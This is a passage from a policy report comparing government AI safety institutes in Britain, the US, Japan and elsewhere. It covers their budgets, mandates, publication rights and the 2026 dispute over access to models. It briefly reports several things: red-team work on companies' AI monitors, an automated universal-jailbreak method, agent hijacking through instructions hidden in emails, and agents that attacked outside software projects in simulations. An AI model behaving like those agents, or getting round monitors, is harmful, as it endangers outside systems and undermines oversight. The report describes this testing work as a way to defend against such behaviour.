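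An easier option is for an institute to publish its agreements with companies and state in each evaluation which projects it shares with the company, what access it had, what advice it gave earlier, and whether any testers used to work there. Readers could then decide how much to trust the result. The UK has done part of this by publishing its memorandum with Google DeepMind. By contrast, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

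Publication rights matter more than most other terms in an agreement. A developer needs time to fix a dangerous flaw, and it can reasonably ask an institute to leave out details that would help attackers. It shouldn't be able to alter the conclusions or delay them indefinitely. With a fixed delay, perhaps 90 days, both sides would know when a report will appear. But such a clause protects an institute only from the developer, and in June 2026 the White House stopped the US center from publishing.

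Outside review can help even when everybody involved is honest. Take the filter with 12 known weaknesses, and suppose a second team had attacked it before the developer fixed anything, without seeing the first team's results. The second team found 10 weaknesses, and the first team had already found six of them, or 60%. If the first team found 60% of all the weaknesses, there were about 20 in total. The two teams together found 16, so about four remained undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

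The estimate is reliable only if the two teams search independently. If they had trained together and used the same methods, they might have found nine of the same weaknesses. The calculation would then put the total at about 13, the number the teams had already found, and the developer would release the filter with false confidence. The best reviewer for an institute is therefore one with different training and methods, such as a university group or another country's institute. After its July 2026 accident, AISI took a step in this direction by sharing the transcripts with METR.

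Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that six American developers (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX) have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The promise is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. If the companies choose and pay the auditors, the fees will again raise doubts about the auditors' independence, and a public institute that takes no money from developers would be a useful check on the auditors' work.

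Somebody also has to check the reviewers. The PCAOB inspects American audit firms, and its 2025 results showed far fewer deficient audits at the four largest than a year earlier. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of so large an improvement by chance at 1 in 14,000. The firms may have become better at auditing, or the inspectors may have changed their methods or become more lenient. A government that appoints a reviewer for its AI institute should make the reviewer publish its methods, so that outsiders can tell whether better results come from changes in the institute or in the review.

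## What has the UK institute gained and lost by doing both?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has combined testing and research since 2023, with more money than any other government AI safety institute, so its record is the best place to look for the benefits and drawbacks of doing both. But AISI has never done only one of the two, so nobody knows what the same people would have achieved with a narrower job. Much of the evidence also comes from AISI itself or from the ministers responsible for it.

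### A research team that became an institute

The government announced the Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 and put £100 million into it. Besides working on safety, the Taskforce was supposed to find new uses for AI in public services and strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. When the institute replaced it that November, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept those other two jobs, and the Taskforce's researchers became the institute's first staff. The institute therefore began as a research team. It had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024, and by May it had more than 30 researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*.

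The ministry's early ideas for research were broad, and included ways of finding bias in training data and of stopping personalised assistants from trapping people in filter bubbles. Peter Kyle narrowed this focus when he renamed the institute in February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that other parts of his department were dealing with bias and AISI would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud.

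Kyle didn't tell AISI to do less research, though. In the same letter he announced the criminal misuse team, which would do research with the Home Office, and told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, open or closed. He also warned that the danger might come from the models themselves as well as from the people misusing them. AISI took that warning further in its research agenda of May 2025, which emphasised finding solutions. By mid-2026 it called itself a "mission-driven research organisation".

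### Money and people

AISI receives £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. DSIT (2026) put AISI's funding for the four years from April 2026 at £240 million, an average of £60 million a year. If the two figures cover the same spending, AISI was facing a small cut before the autumn.

In the October 2026 Budget, the Chancellor, John Healey, gave AISI an additional £120 million, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. If AISI spreads the money evenly over the same four years, its funding will average £90 million a year. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the government intends the increase to support both testing and research.

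These totals don't show how much AISI spends on each role, but its blog gives a rough idea. Of the about 40 posts AISI published between January and late October 2026, more than half reported tests of models or better ways of testing them, and only a handful were mainly about making models safer. Posts are a poor measure of effort, because a proof can take a year and a model test two weeks, but they show little sign that alignment theory has taken over the institute.

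AISI's leadership has changed a lot. Irving has left, and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). New leaders have also replaced the interim director, a former head of AI at the intelligence agency GCHQ. This turnover is probably a bigger risk for research than for testing. Developers will keep releasing models for AISI to test whoever is in charge, but its alignment plan grew out of one person's ideas about debate.

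### What the tests have found

AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by July 2026. The most convincing evidence that these tests were useful comes from the companies' reports on their models. Transformer noted that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that AISI found, and none that the US center found. Developers have much less reason to invent faults in their own products than to advertise government testing, which makes them look careful.

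Official descriptions are vaguer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the ministry's annual report, write that AISI has identified "dozens of vulnerabilities". The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI's testing had found "a large number", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Neither description shows how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the developers would have found anyway.

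A better example of how the tests help a government came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. The following week, ministers warned British business leaders that AI was becoming able to do the work of highly skilled hackers. The UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) cited AISI's finding that Mythos was a substantial advance in cyber offence. Ministers could rely on their own scientists' results instead of the company's publicity, and had them in time to be useful. An institute that did no mitigation research could have given them the same warning.

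AISI has also pooled two years of results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. Models' success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from less than 5% to more than 40% in two years, and the length of some cyber tasks they could finish unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, as DIGIT reported. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level cyber task requiring up to ten years of experience for the first time, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*.

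The report was soon out of date. By May 2026, AISI had found that task length was doubling faster than before and that the newest models were ahead of its earlier trends. Task length nearly triples in a year if it doubles every eight months, but grows eightfold if it doubles every four. A minister who planned around the December figure would have been relying on an outdated estimate within half a year. AISI can notice such changes only by testing regularly, which is a good reason to protect the testing budget from its other work.

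### Software that other institutes use

AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, in the spring of 2024. Evaluators use it to write prompts, give a model tools, hold long exchanges with the model and have another model mark the answers. AISI has since added dozens of ready-made tests, a toolkit for confining agents to a test environment, and a program for analysing transcripts. In June 2026 it released parts of the wider system that its researchers use.

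Several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. DSIT called it "an international reference point". Neither source gave a number of users or an estimate of the work saved. But outsiders can judge Inspect more easily than most of AISI's achievements, because anybody can download it and see whether it works. They can't check, for example, a vulnerability that AISI reported privately to a developer.

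Inspect is a by-product of testing, and an institute that only evaluated models could have built it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like it to become the standard tool for governments, charities, testing firms and AI companies, which they accept would need sustained government support. Engineers who keep maintaining Inspect for outside users have less time to build AISI's own tests.

### An experiment with 77,000 people

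*Science* published an AISI study in December 2025 on how chatbots change people's political opinions. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to AI models about political issues. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues. The researchers measured how far the conversations moved people's views and checked the accuracy of about 467,000 claims the models made.

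Extra training after basic training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. These are relative increases, so if an ordinary model moved people by 10 points on a 100-point scale, one that was 51% more persuasive would move them by about 15. Using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the individual generally made less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

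This was original research, and running last year's tests would not have produced its findings, which bear directly on testing. Evaluators who test only the version a developer releases could underestimate the danger, since someone with an open-weight model can add the persuasive training themselves. They could also waste effort by concentrating on the largest models.

It is less clear whether a government needed to do the study itself. Some of Hackenburg's co-authors worked at universities, and a well-funded university group could probably have led it. AI companies had less incentive to, because few would want to publicise how well their products can mislead voters. The study also suggests that Kyle's change of emphasis was less restrictive than it sounded. He had dropped bias and freedom of speech, but AISI continued to work on political influence and published a separate study of chatbots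 and voters that September.

### Paying other people to do alignment research

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. By February 2026 it had raised £27 million, which paid for 60 projects at first and a few more later. Roughly one application in 13 succeeded. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

Much of the fund's support came from outside AISI. The Canadian and Australian institutes contributed, as did the British funding bodies UKRI and ARIA and several charities and investors. Anthropic also contributed, and Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. By leading the fund, AISI has attracted more money to alignment research than it could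 easily have provided from its own budget.

The drawback is that AISI now has a conflict of interest, because it runs a fund with companies whose models it tests. The conflict is milder than it would be if the companies paid AISI's testers, because the money goes to outside researchers. A Google DeepMind scientist also sat on the advisory board at the launch, alongside academics and the head of the research group Redwood. Alignment specialists are scarce enough that a board without industry links would have been hard to assemble. AISI could still make the arrangement easier to trust by publishing how much each company gives and who helps choose the projects.

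Grants also take up staff time. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* offers recipients an expert researcher to discuss ideas with throughout the project. If each of 60 projects used one day of a researcher's time a month, they would use 60 days a month, or about three people working full-time. Reading the applications must have taken time too. If two people each spent an hour on each of 800 applications, they used 1,600 hours, close to a full working year for one person.

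AISI was already funding research when Cavanaugh and Camilleri warned it against becoming a research funder. It had awarded 20 grants for research on making society more resilient to AI and launched a £5 million Challenge Fund, which Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes as offering grants of up to £200,000. AISI doesn't expect to run another programme like the Alignment Project in 2026, though it plans more academic grants. It is too early to tell whether the first funded projects have produced better alignment methods.

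### Where the roles helped each other, and where they competed

AI control is the best example of research that led to better testing. AISI's early work on simulated defences prepared its staff to test real ones, and by July 2026 a team was attacking the monitors inside frontier AI companies. AISI probably couldn't have offered this service if its staff had only started learning how monitors fail once companies had built them.

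Research on attacks probably helped in a similar way. In February 2026 AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a protected model to comply with many harmful requests. A team that can generate such attacks automatically can put safeguards through a much harder test than a team with a list of known attacks. The law firm Burges Salmon also mentions universal jailbreaks and automated improvement of attacks in its summary of the institutes' earlier work with Anthropic.

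Evaluation work has also helped the research. The agents' behaviour in the July 2026 accident gave AISI's alignment researchers a real failure to study, while alignment researchers elsewhere often have to invent their examples. By the end of September, the AISI team was testing newer models for the same behaviour in simulations.

The examples of competition are less well documented, partly because organisations rarely publish what they left undone. AISI's cyber team builds new ranges and also tests unreleased models, so a run of model launches presumably delays the next range. The accident occupied engineers and alignment researchers for months. These conflicts are within testing, or between testing and its aftermath, and an institute that only evaluated models would have had most of them too.

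Some of the other work is harder to defend as part of either role. In February 2026 AISI published a pilot study, done with the government's new Future of Work Unit, of how much AI improves workplace productivity. The subject is important, but an economics department could have run the study without security-cleared staff or early access to models. If AISI is overstretched, it would be more sensible to cut this kind of project than its work on control.

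Success has also brought more requests. According to 10 Downing Street, Andy Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries at the end of November 2026, on top of its work helping developers evaluate their models and preparing proposals for international standards. The Budget provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, as AISI had just spent the autumn doing. The new unit could take over some of AISI's work, but it will probably recruit the same sort of people.

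### The access episode of autumn 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 at the beginning of September 2026 without giving it to AISI first (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Anthropic had said that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to The Indian Express. De Zoete pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and credited AISI's "trusted relationships" with developers (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*).

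On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official said the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Ministers never publicly confirmed that AISI had lost access to any model other than Anthropic's.

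The timing was embarrassing because Burnham had spent that week at the United Nations in New York promoting AISI as a leader in international AI safety.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind. Narayan announced the next day that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name the others or say whether AISI had finally received Mythos 5.1.

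Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two news reports. But when the Telegraph's story appeared, AISI had gone about 40 days without Mythos 5.1, counting from its release.

It's also uncertain why Anthropic withheld the model. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, and LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* both attribute the decision to the White House's request. But Anthropic had already held the model back for about three weeks when the request became public. The administration may have asked privately before then, which would fit the official's remark about its policy. However, that explanation is hard to reconcile with the fact that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

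A lot of AISI's work continued in the meantime. On 28 September it published its finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software projects in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made after the July accident, and soon afterwards it released Transect, a free tool for following what an agent did during a long test. The Alignment Project's researchers didn't need Anthropic's newest model either.

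This is weaker evidence than it seems, because AISI must have started most of that work before 24 September, and almost any organisation can keep publishing for 17 days. A year without access would be a much harder test. AISI could still examine open-weight models, but it estimated that the best of these were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, so it would be warning ministers about the previous generation of models. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, closed models could complete tasks two to three times as long as the best open-weight models.

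AISI could test some closed models after their release, but that wouldn't have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had offered only to selected American organisations. In April, ministers had published a letter warning businesses, based on AISI's tests, the week after Anthropic announced another model. For Mythos 5.1, they would have had to rely on Anthropic's description or whatever the Americans chose to share.

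AISI's research probably didn't help it regain access. Press accounts credit Narayan's lobbying and don't mention research. The reason for the request was that the White House wanted the first look at American models, and good British research on alignment would not have changed that.

AISI's expertise may have helped indirectly, by giving Narayan something to offer. The American and British institutes had published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 as recently as July, and developers had benefited from AISI's attacks on their safeguards. An administration worried about the security of its own systems had some reason to want those testers involved. If this influenced the decision, the useful skill was finding faults in models and safeguards, which is much closer to evaluation than to alignment theory. Narayan didn't assume the arrangement would last. He said Britain relies on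 technology from elsewhere and has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported.

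## What does the US center's record show?

The US center tests many of the same frontier models as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), but on a much smaller budget. Since June 2025, its mandate has mostly covered evaluation and standards, which makes it the nearest real example of a narrow institute. But in 2026 it lost two directors and, at least for a time, its freedom to publish, so it is hard to tell which of its problems came from the narrow mandate and which from turmoil in Washington that year.

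### A new mandate in 2025, mostly a new name in 2026

One stated goal of the institute that the Biden administration announced in 2023 was to advance the science of AI safety, which left room for almost any research, including work on safeguards and alignment. At an awards ceremony in May 2025, Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, described a narrower service, a place where people could ask whether anybody had checked a model and whether it was safe. "We're not going to regulate it," he added, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

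Two days after Lutnick's remarks, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the planned name kept the word "safety" and that an early draft of the announcement gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. On 3 June, Lutnick instead named it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*.

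The center became industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and collaborative research. NIST lists six duties for it. Staff test models for "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, compare American systems with foreign ones, and look for backdoors in models from hostile countries. They also help write guidelines and voluntary standards, and develop testing methods with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. The sixth duty, guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation, seems closer to trade diplomacy.

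None of the six duties mentions alignment, and they cover safeguards only indirectly, through guidelines for making AI systems more secure. The broader goal of advancing safety science was gone. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the change on behalf of an advocacy group as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name, which was a fair description of the testing work.

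The renaming of autumn 2026 changed much less. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order defines the new term to include everything that federal law already defined as AI, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. The center's duties kept almost the same wording as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

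### What the center has produced

By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that developers hadn't yet released, according to NIST. Experts from other agencies could take part. The number of evaluations is hard to interpret because an evaluation may take a few days or several months, and outsiders can't read most of the results.

The center's public reports on Chinese models are more informative. In July 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June for anybody to download. The model was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It was about as capable overall as an American model from six months earlier, and at hacking it matched one from four months earlier. AISI had separately estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind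 at hacking, so the two findings support each other.

The center combines the results of many tests using item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so the center can compare models even if it didn't give them all the same tests. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the lower-scoring model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. The higher-scoring model then has odds of 10 to 1, so it solves the task about 91% of the time.

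The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), also provides a good argument for evaluators to build their own tests. GLM-5.2 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by six points (75% to 81%) on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. It trailed by 36 points (42% to 78%) on PortBench, a private test the center had built in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language. The center also found GLM-5.2 significantly worse on PortBench than Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had claimed that its model's coding ability was roughly between those of the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

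One possible reason is that the models had seen the public problems, or similar ones, during training. PortBench may also be harder or reward different skills, so contamination may not explain the whole difference. Either way, a center that ran only public tests would have told ministers and companies that the Chinese model was closer to the American ones than it probably was. Public mathematics tests were even less useful, since every model in the comparison scored 95% or more.

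Eight of the 12 current benchmarks in the report were the center's own, though several were collections of existing competition problems. The staff had also built a program that searches for ways to hijack an AI agent, for example by hiding instructions in an email the agent will read. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. Attacks tailored to it needed more attempts than those on other open models but fewer than on the American closed models.

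Some of this work would count as research under the OECD's definition. The center also saves money by borrowing tools, and it ran at least two of the tests with AISI's Inspect software.

The center can direct research without doing all of it, as it did with DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI published in October 2026. The two organisations had signed a research agreement in February 2025, and a Scale executive told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject. DualChem has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically got half the questions right, while the best got about two-thirds. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. The first benchmark came 20 months after the agreement, which is slow for a field where tests go out of date within a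 year.

NIST does related research outside the center. In 2026 it revived a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, and one of the consortium's six groups works on evaluation science, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The consortium already had about 280 members, but NIST has published so little about its meetings that it's hard to say what they have achieved. In July NIST also announced a platform that will grade models on data it doesn't share (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

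The research that continued after the change of mandate is therefore mostly about testing. The center has no public alignment programme like AISI's, although its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. He joined while the institute still had its broader goals, so his case shows that a narrow institute can keep such people for a while, but not that it can recruit them.

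### The events of 2026

MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that in April the White House forced out Collin Burns within days of his arrival as director, after realising that he used to work for Anthropic. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, replaced him. At around the same time Lutnick invited two White House officials, science director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center. The public learned of the invitation only in October, from a report by The Information that CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* summarised.

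On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that assigned much of the center's area of work to other agencies. He told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The NSA's director would decide which models the process covered. Developers who took part would give the government access to those models up to 30 days before other trusted users. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA would both set the standard and judge whether a model met it, with no outside expert to catch its mistakes.

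Also in June, the Commerce Department required export licences for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The center is part of that department and seems to have tested at least one of the models days before Anthropic switched them off. But Transformer found little sign that the center's results had affected the decision, which it attributed to a struggle among people with influence over the president, including the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described an AI team "taking shape on the fly" as two of its main architects withdrew.

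The center did help deal with the consequences of a decision that others had made. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Politico report that Fall led talks with senior Anthropic executives about restoring access to the models.

In June, Cairncross and other officials also told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out the executive order. Some of their colleagues were annoyed because they thought Trump's order had set up a new group to do what the center was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times.

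On 26 June Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about the halt, asking them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that publishing results helps other researchers and that the center's report on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He did not object to the NSA's new role and wanted the two bodies to work together.

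Fall resigned in July after three months. An official said everyone had understood his appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head and still had both jobs in November.

In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) revealed that center staff were informally reporting to the White House.

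### What stopped in June?

The June order concerned public assessments of models, and the center kept testing for the government. Some public assessments still appeared after the order. The GLM-5.2 report came out on 17 July, and a joint assessment with AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, appeared the same month. The Associated Press was therefore too broad when it wrote in November that the center had stopped publishing its research.

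Officials may have exempted Chinese models, since reports on them served the administration's aim of showing that American AI was ahead. They may instead have approved each report separately, or relaxed the rule for a few weeks after Budd's letter. In August members of Congress were still asking why the reports had stopped. In late November the center's website still featured the GLM-5.2 report among its news, which suggests that the center had published few if any assessments since the two in July.

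The halt affected American models most. The GLM-5.2 report gave some of their scores for comparison, including scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but a company deciding whether to trust an American model would have wanted a report on that model's weaknesses.

Research on how to test models continued to appear. Scale AI published DualChem in October, and NIST published its draft guidance on measuring uplift on 24 November. Officials have less reason to stop a paper on methods than an evaluation of a named company's model. A narrow institute therefore has a practical reason to do evaluation science, because it may be able to publish that work when it can't publish test results.

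The White House is also keeping its own testing arrangements secret. In September it reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for documents about its voluntary testing framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House later declined to hand over key documents. The framework gives the center a role in testing models before release, but the public can't see how large that role is.

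### How does it compare with Britain's institute?

AISI's budget of £66 million, roughly $85 million, is 8.5 times the center's regular $10 million and 5.7 times the $15 million it has with its loan. If AISI's funding rises to an average of £90 million after the October Budget and the center's doesn't change, the ratios will be nearly 12 and nearly 8.

The gap in staff is smaller than the gap in budget. AISI has more than three times as many people as the US center, according to Transformer, so on the lower budget ratio it has somewhat less than twice as much money per person. AISI spends some of that money on grants to outsiders.

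Money is only one of several differences between the two:

| | UK institute | US center |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan |
| Published remit | Testing, research on safeguards and alignment, grants | Testing, standards, collaborative research |
| Power to compel developers | None | None |
| Place in government | Cabinet Office | NIST, with informal reporting to the White House |
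| Leadership in November 2026 | Two directors | An acting director who also runs NIST |

AISI also seems to have more influence than the US center. OpenAI and Anthropic credited AISI, but not the US center, with finding weaknesses in their 2026 models. British ministers have relied on AISI's tests, and its chief technology officer was also the prime minister's AI adviser. But the companies' reports are evidence of influence on products, while the dispute over export licences was about influence on a president. The US center has also improved products, including ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

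### Why did the center have so little influence?

No federal official or AI company is legally required to listen to the center, a limitation that Transformer emphasizes. Nobody has to listen to AISI either, so this can't explain the difference between them. A law setting out the center's duties might still have made it harder for officials to halt its reports.

The center's narrow mandate doesn't explain what happened in June very well. Anthropic's models worried the government because they were good at hacking, which is one of the risks the center exists to test for. The center had tested at least one of the models and still had little effect on the decision, and a team working on alignment theory would hardly have changed that. The mandate may matter more to how many weaknesses companies credit each body with finding. AISI's research on attacking safeguards may have helped its testers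 find more.

A lack of money could also explain why the center found fewer faults, since a small staff can test only a few things thoroughly. It less easily explains why officials ignored results they already had. But a larger body might have had more senior people in the discussions, and the NSA, to which Trump gave much of the hacking work, is much larger than the center.

There is more direct evidence for politics. The White House removed a director because of where he used to work, and its officials ordered the halt to publication. The way the center changed over time also supports this explanation. Its mandate and legal powers hardly changed between June 2025 and November 2026, but its ability to publish and its control over its staff changed a great deal.

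Timing weakens even this comparison. AI's hacking ability became a pressing security matter when Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026, just as the White House tightened its control over the center. More powerful agencies might have taken over testing under any president. The earlier period can't separate the effects of a narrower remit from those of new political leaders either, because the broader mandate disappeared after a change of administration. A comparison of two countries that differ in funding, remit, leadership and political system can't show how much each difference matters.

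The center's influence may even be growing, because the three officials who were due to move would be closer to decision-makers. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, worries about the secrecy that comes with treating model safety as a national security matter. If the center's advice now carries more weight in the White House but its reports stay private, outsiders won't be able to tell whether officials follow its findings or ask it to change them.

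## How do other countries divide the work?

Most governments have neither Britain's budget for an AI safety institute nor America's influence over the leading developers, so they have had to decide which jobs to give a small institute and which to leave to research organisations, companies or allies. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), an April draft plan from Japan's Cabinet Office for strengthening the country's own institute, sorts national approaches into three models. The British and American governments employ their own testers, the EU and France work through law and market rules, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea rely on open-source tools and their research communities. Japan hoped to combine the strengths of all three.

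France fits this scheme awkwardly, because its institute includes a testing laboratory and a large research organisation. A comparison by task is more useful:

| | Who directs the work | Who does the research | Who tests models | Published or presented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Cabinet Office and other ministries | National laboratories, contractors, a small in-house team | The institute takes part in joint tests and is building its own test environment | Guides for companies, free testing software |
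| Canada | Industry ministry; a research charity for grants | Grant holders, National Research Council | Government projects, including joint tests | Advice on reporting evaluations |
| Singapore | University institute with a government partner | The institute | The institute, which also leads joint tests | Advice on testing whole AI systems |
| South Korea | Institute inside a state research organisation | The institute | The institute | Work on attacking models that handle several media |
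| France | Government and four existing agencies | Mainly the agencies | The agencies, including a measurement laboratory | Advice on testing with few resources |
| EU | European Commission | AI Office with the Commission's research service | AI Office; developers must also assess their own models | A paper in *Science* on how much testing to require |
| Australia | Industry department | The national science agency, among others | Takes part in joint tests | An account of a multilingual test |

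### Japan changes its mind

Japan's institute, now J-AISI, began with a narrow remit. *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (AISI Japan, 2024), a set of slides from June 2024, includes the line "AISI is not an R&D organization". The staff would survey the field, examine ways of testing AI, help write standards, and bring companies and researchers together, while national laboratories would do the research. J-AISI's (2025) overview of its partners' projects includes methods for evaluating AI in many fields, ways of checking a model's statements against the web, and a large safety experiment with human evaluators.

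In April 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office concluded that J-AISI didn't have the people or resources for research on evaluation, so it could neither build its own tools nor test models itself. It wasn't checking models for backdoors or deliberate malfunctions. Its 31 staff, some of them on loan from other jobs, were mostly writing guides for companies.

J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), published a week earlier, is more positive. It describes a free AI testing tool that J-AISI developed and released in September 2025. The two accounts are probably compatible. The Cabinet Office explained that J-AISI had hired NEC and other companies to build a tool that automatically checks for harmful answers, and had then released it under its own name. J-AISI had also given other countries a Japanese safety dataset that a national laboratory had made.

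Using other people's work is sensible for a small body. The more worrying criticism was that J-AISI had failed to steer its partners. The laboratories had the expertise, but J-AISI only used whatever they produced. This fits the argument that an institute needs to do some research itself before it can direct much research by others.

But a few more researchers wouldn't have solved J-AISI's other problems. It answers to a council of 12 ministries and agencies and calls itself a "virtual organization", whose members follow different rules for handling information. J-AISI said this structure made it hard to respond quickly, and that limits on civil servants' pay made it hard to recruit.

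By the time these criticisms appeared, the government had decided to spend much more. For fiscal 2025, it provided ¥8.8 billion to strengthen J-AISI, 23 times the ¥380 million in the previous year's supplementary budget. The new money, also from a supplementary budget, is about £44 million at the exchange rate the Cabinet Office used, or two-thirds of what Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) receives in a year. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked for a staff of 200 to match Britain's, but the Cabinet Office plans to reach only 100 by fiscal 2028. Ministries were preparing to lend J-AISI 13 officials, including five to work on guidelines and related schemes for particular industries and only three to work on AI security.

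At least some of the money will go to contractors. *AISIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), from Japan's economy ministry (経済産業省), sets out a scheme in which companies build tools and test data for J-AISI. The scheme's main targets are one guide, one tool for assessing the risks of the newest AI systems, three datasets and one evaluation program.

By July 2026, J-AISI's slides had dropped the statement that it is not an R&D organisation, and the organisation chart included an "Evaluation & Research Team" (J-AISI, 2026). That month, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) also gave J-AISI the job of testing highly capable frontier models for threats to national security. Ministries are supposed to set up ways of using the results in their own rules and guidelines.

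The 2024 line therefore no longer describes what Japan wants, though it still describes much of how J-AISI works. The new research is mostly evaluation science and tool-building. The plan also mentions safeguards, and a national laboratory will study the safety of robots that work alongside people, but J-AISI has no alignment programme like Britain's. Japan tried relying on other people's methods and found that it needed researchers to test models. This does not show that every institute should do mitigation research.

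### Research outside the ministry

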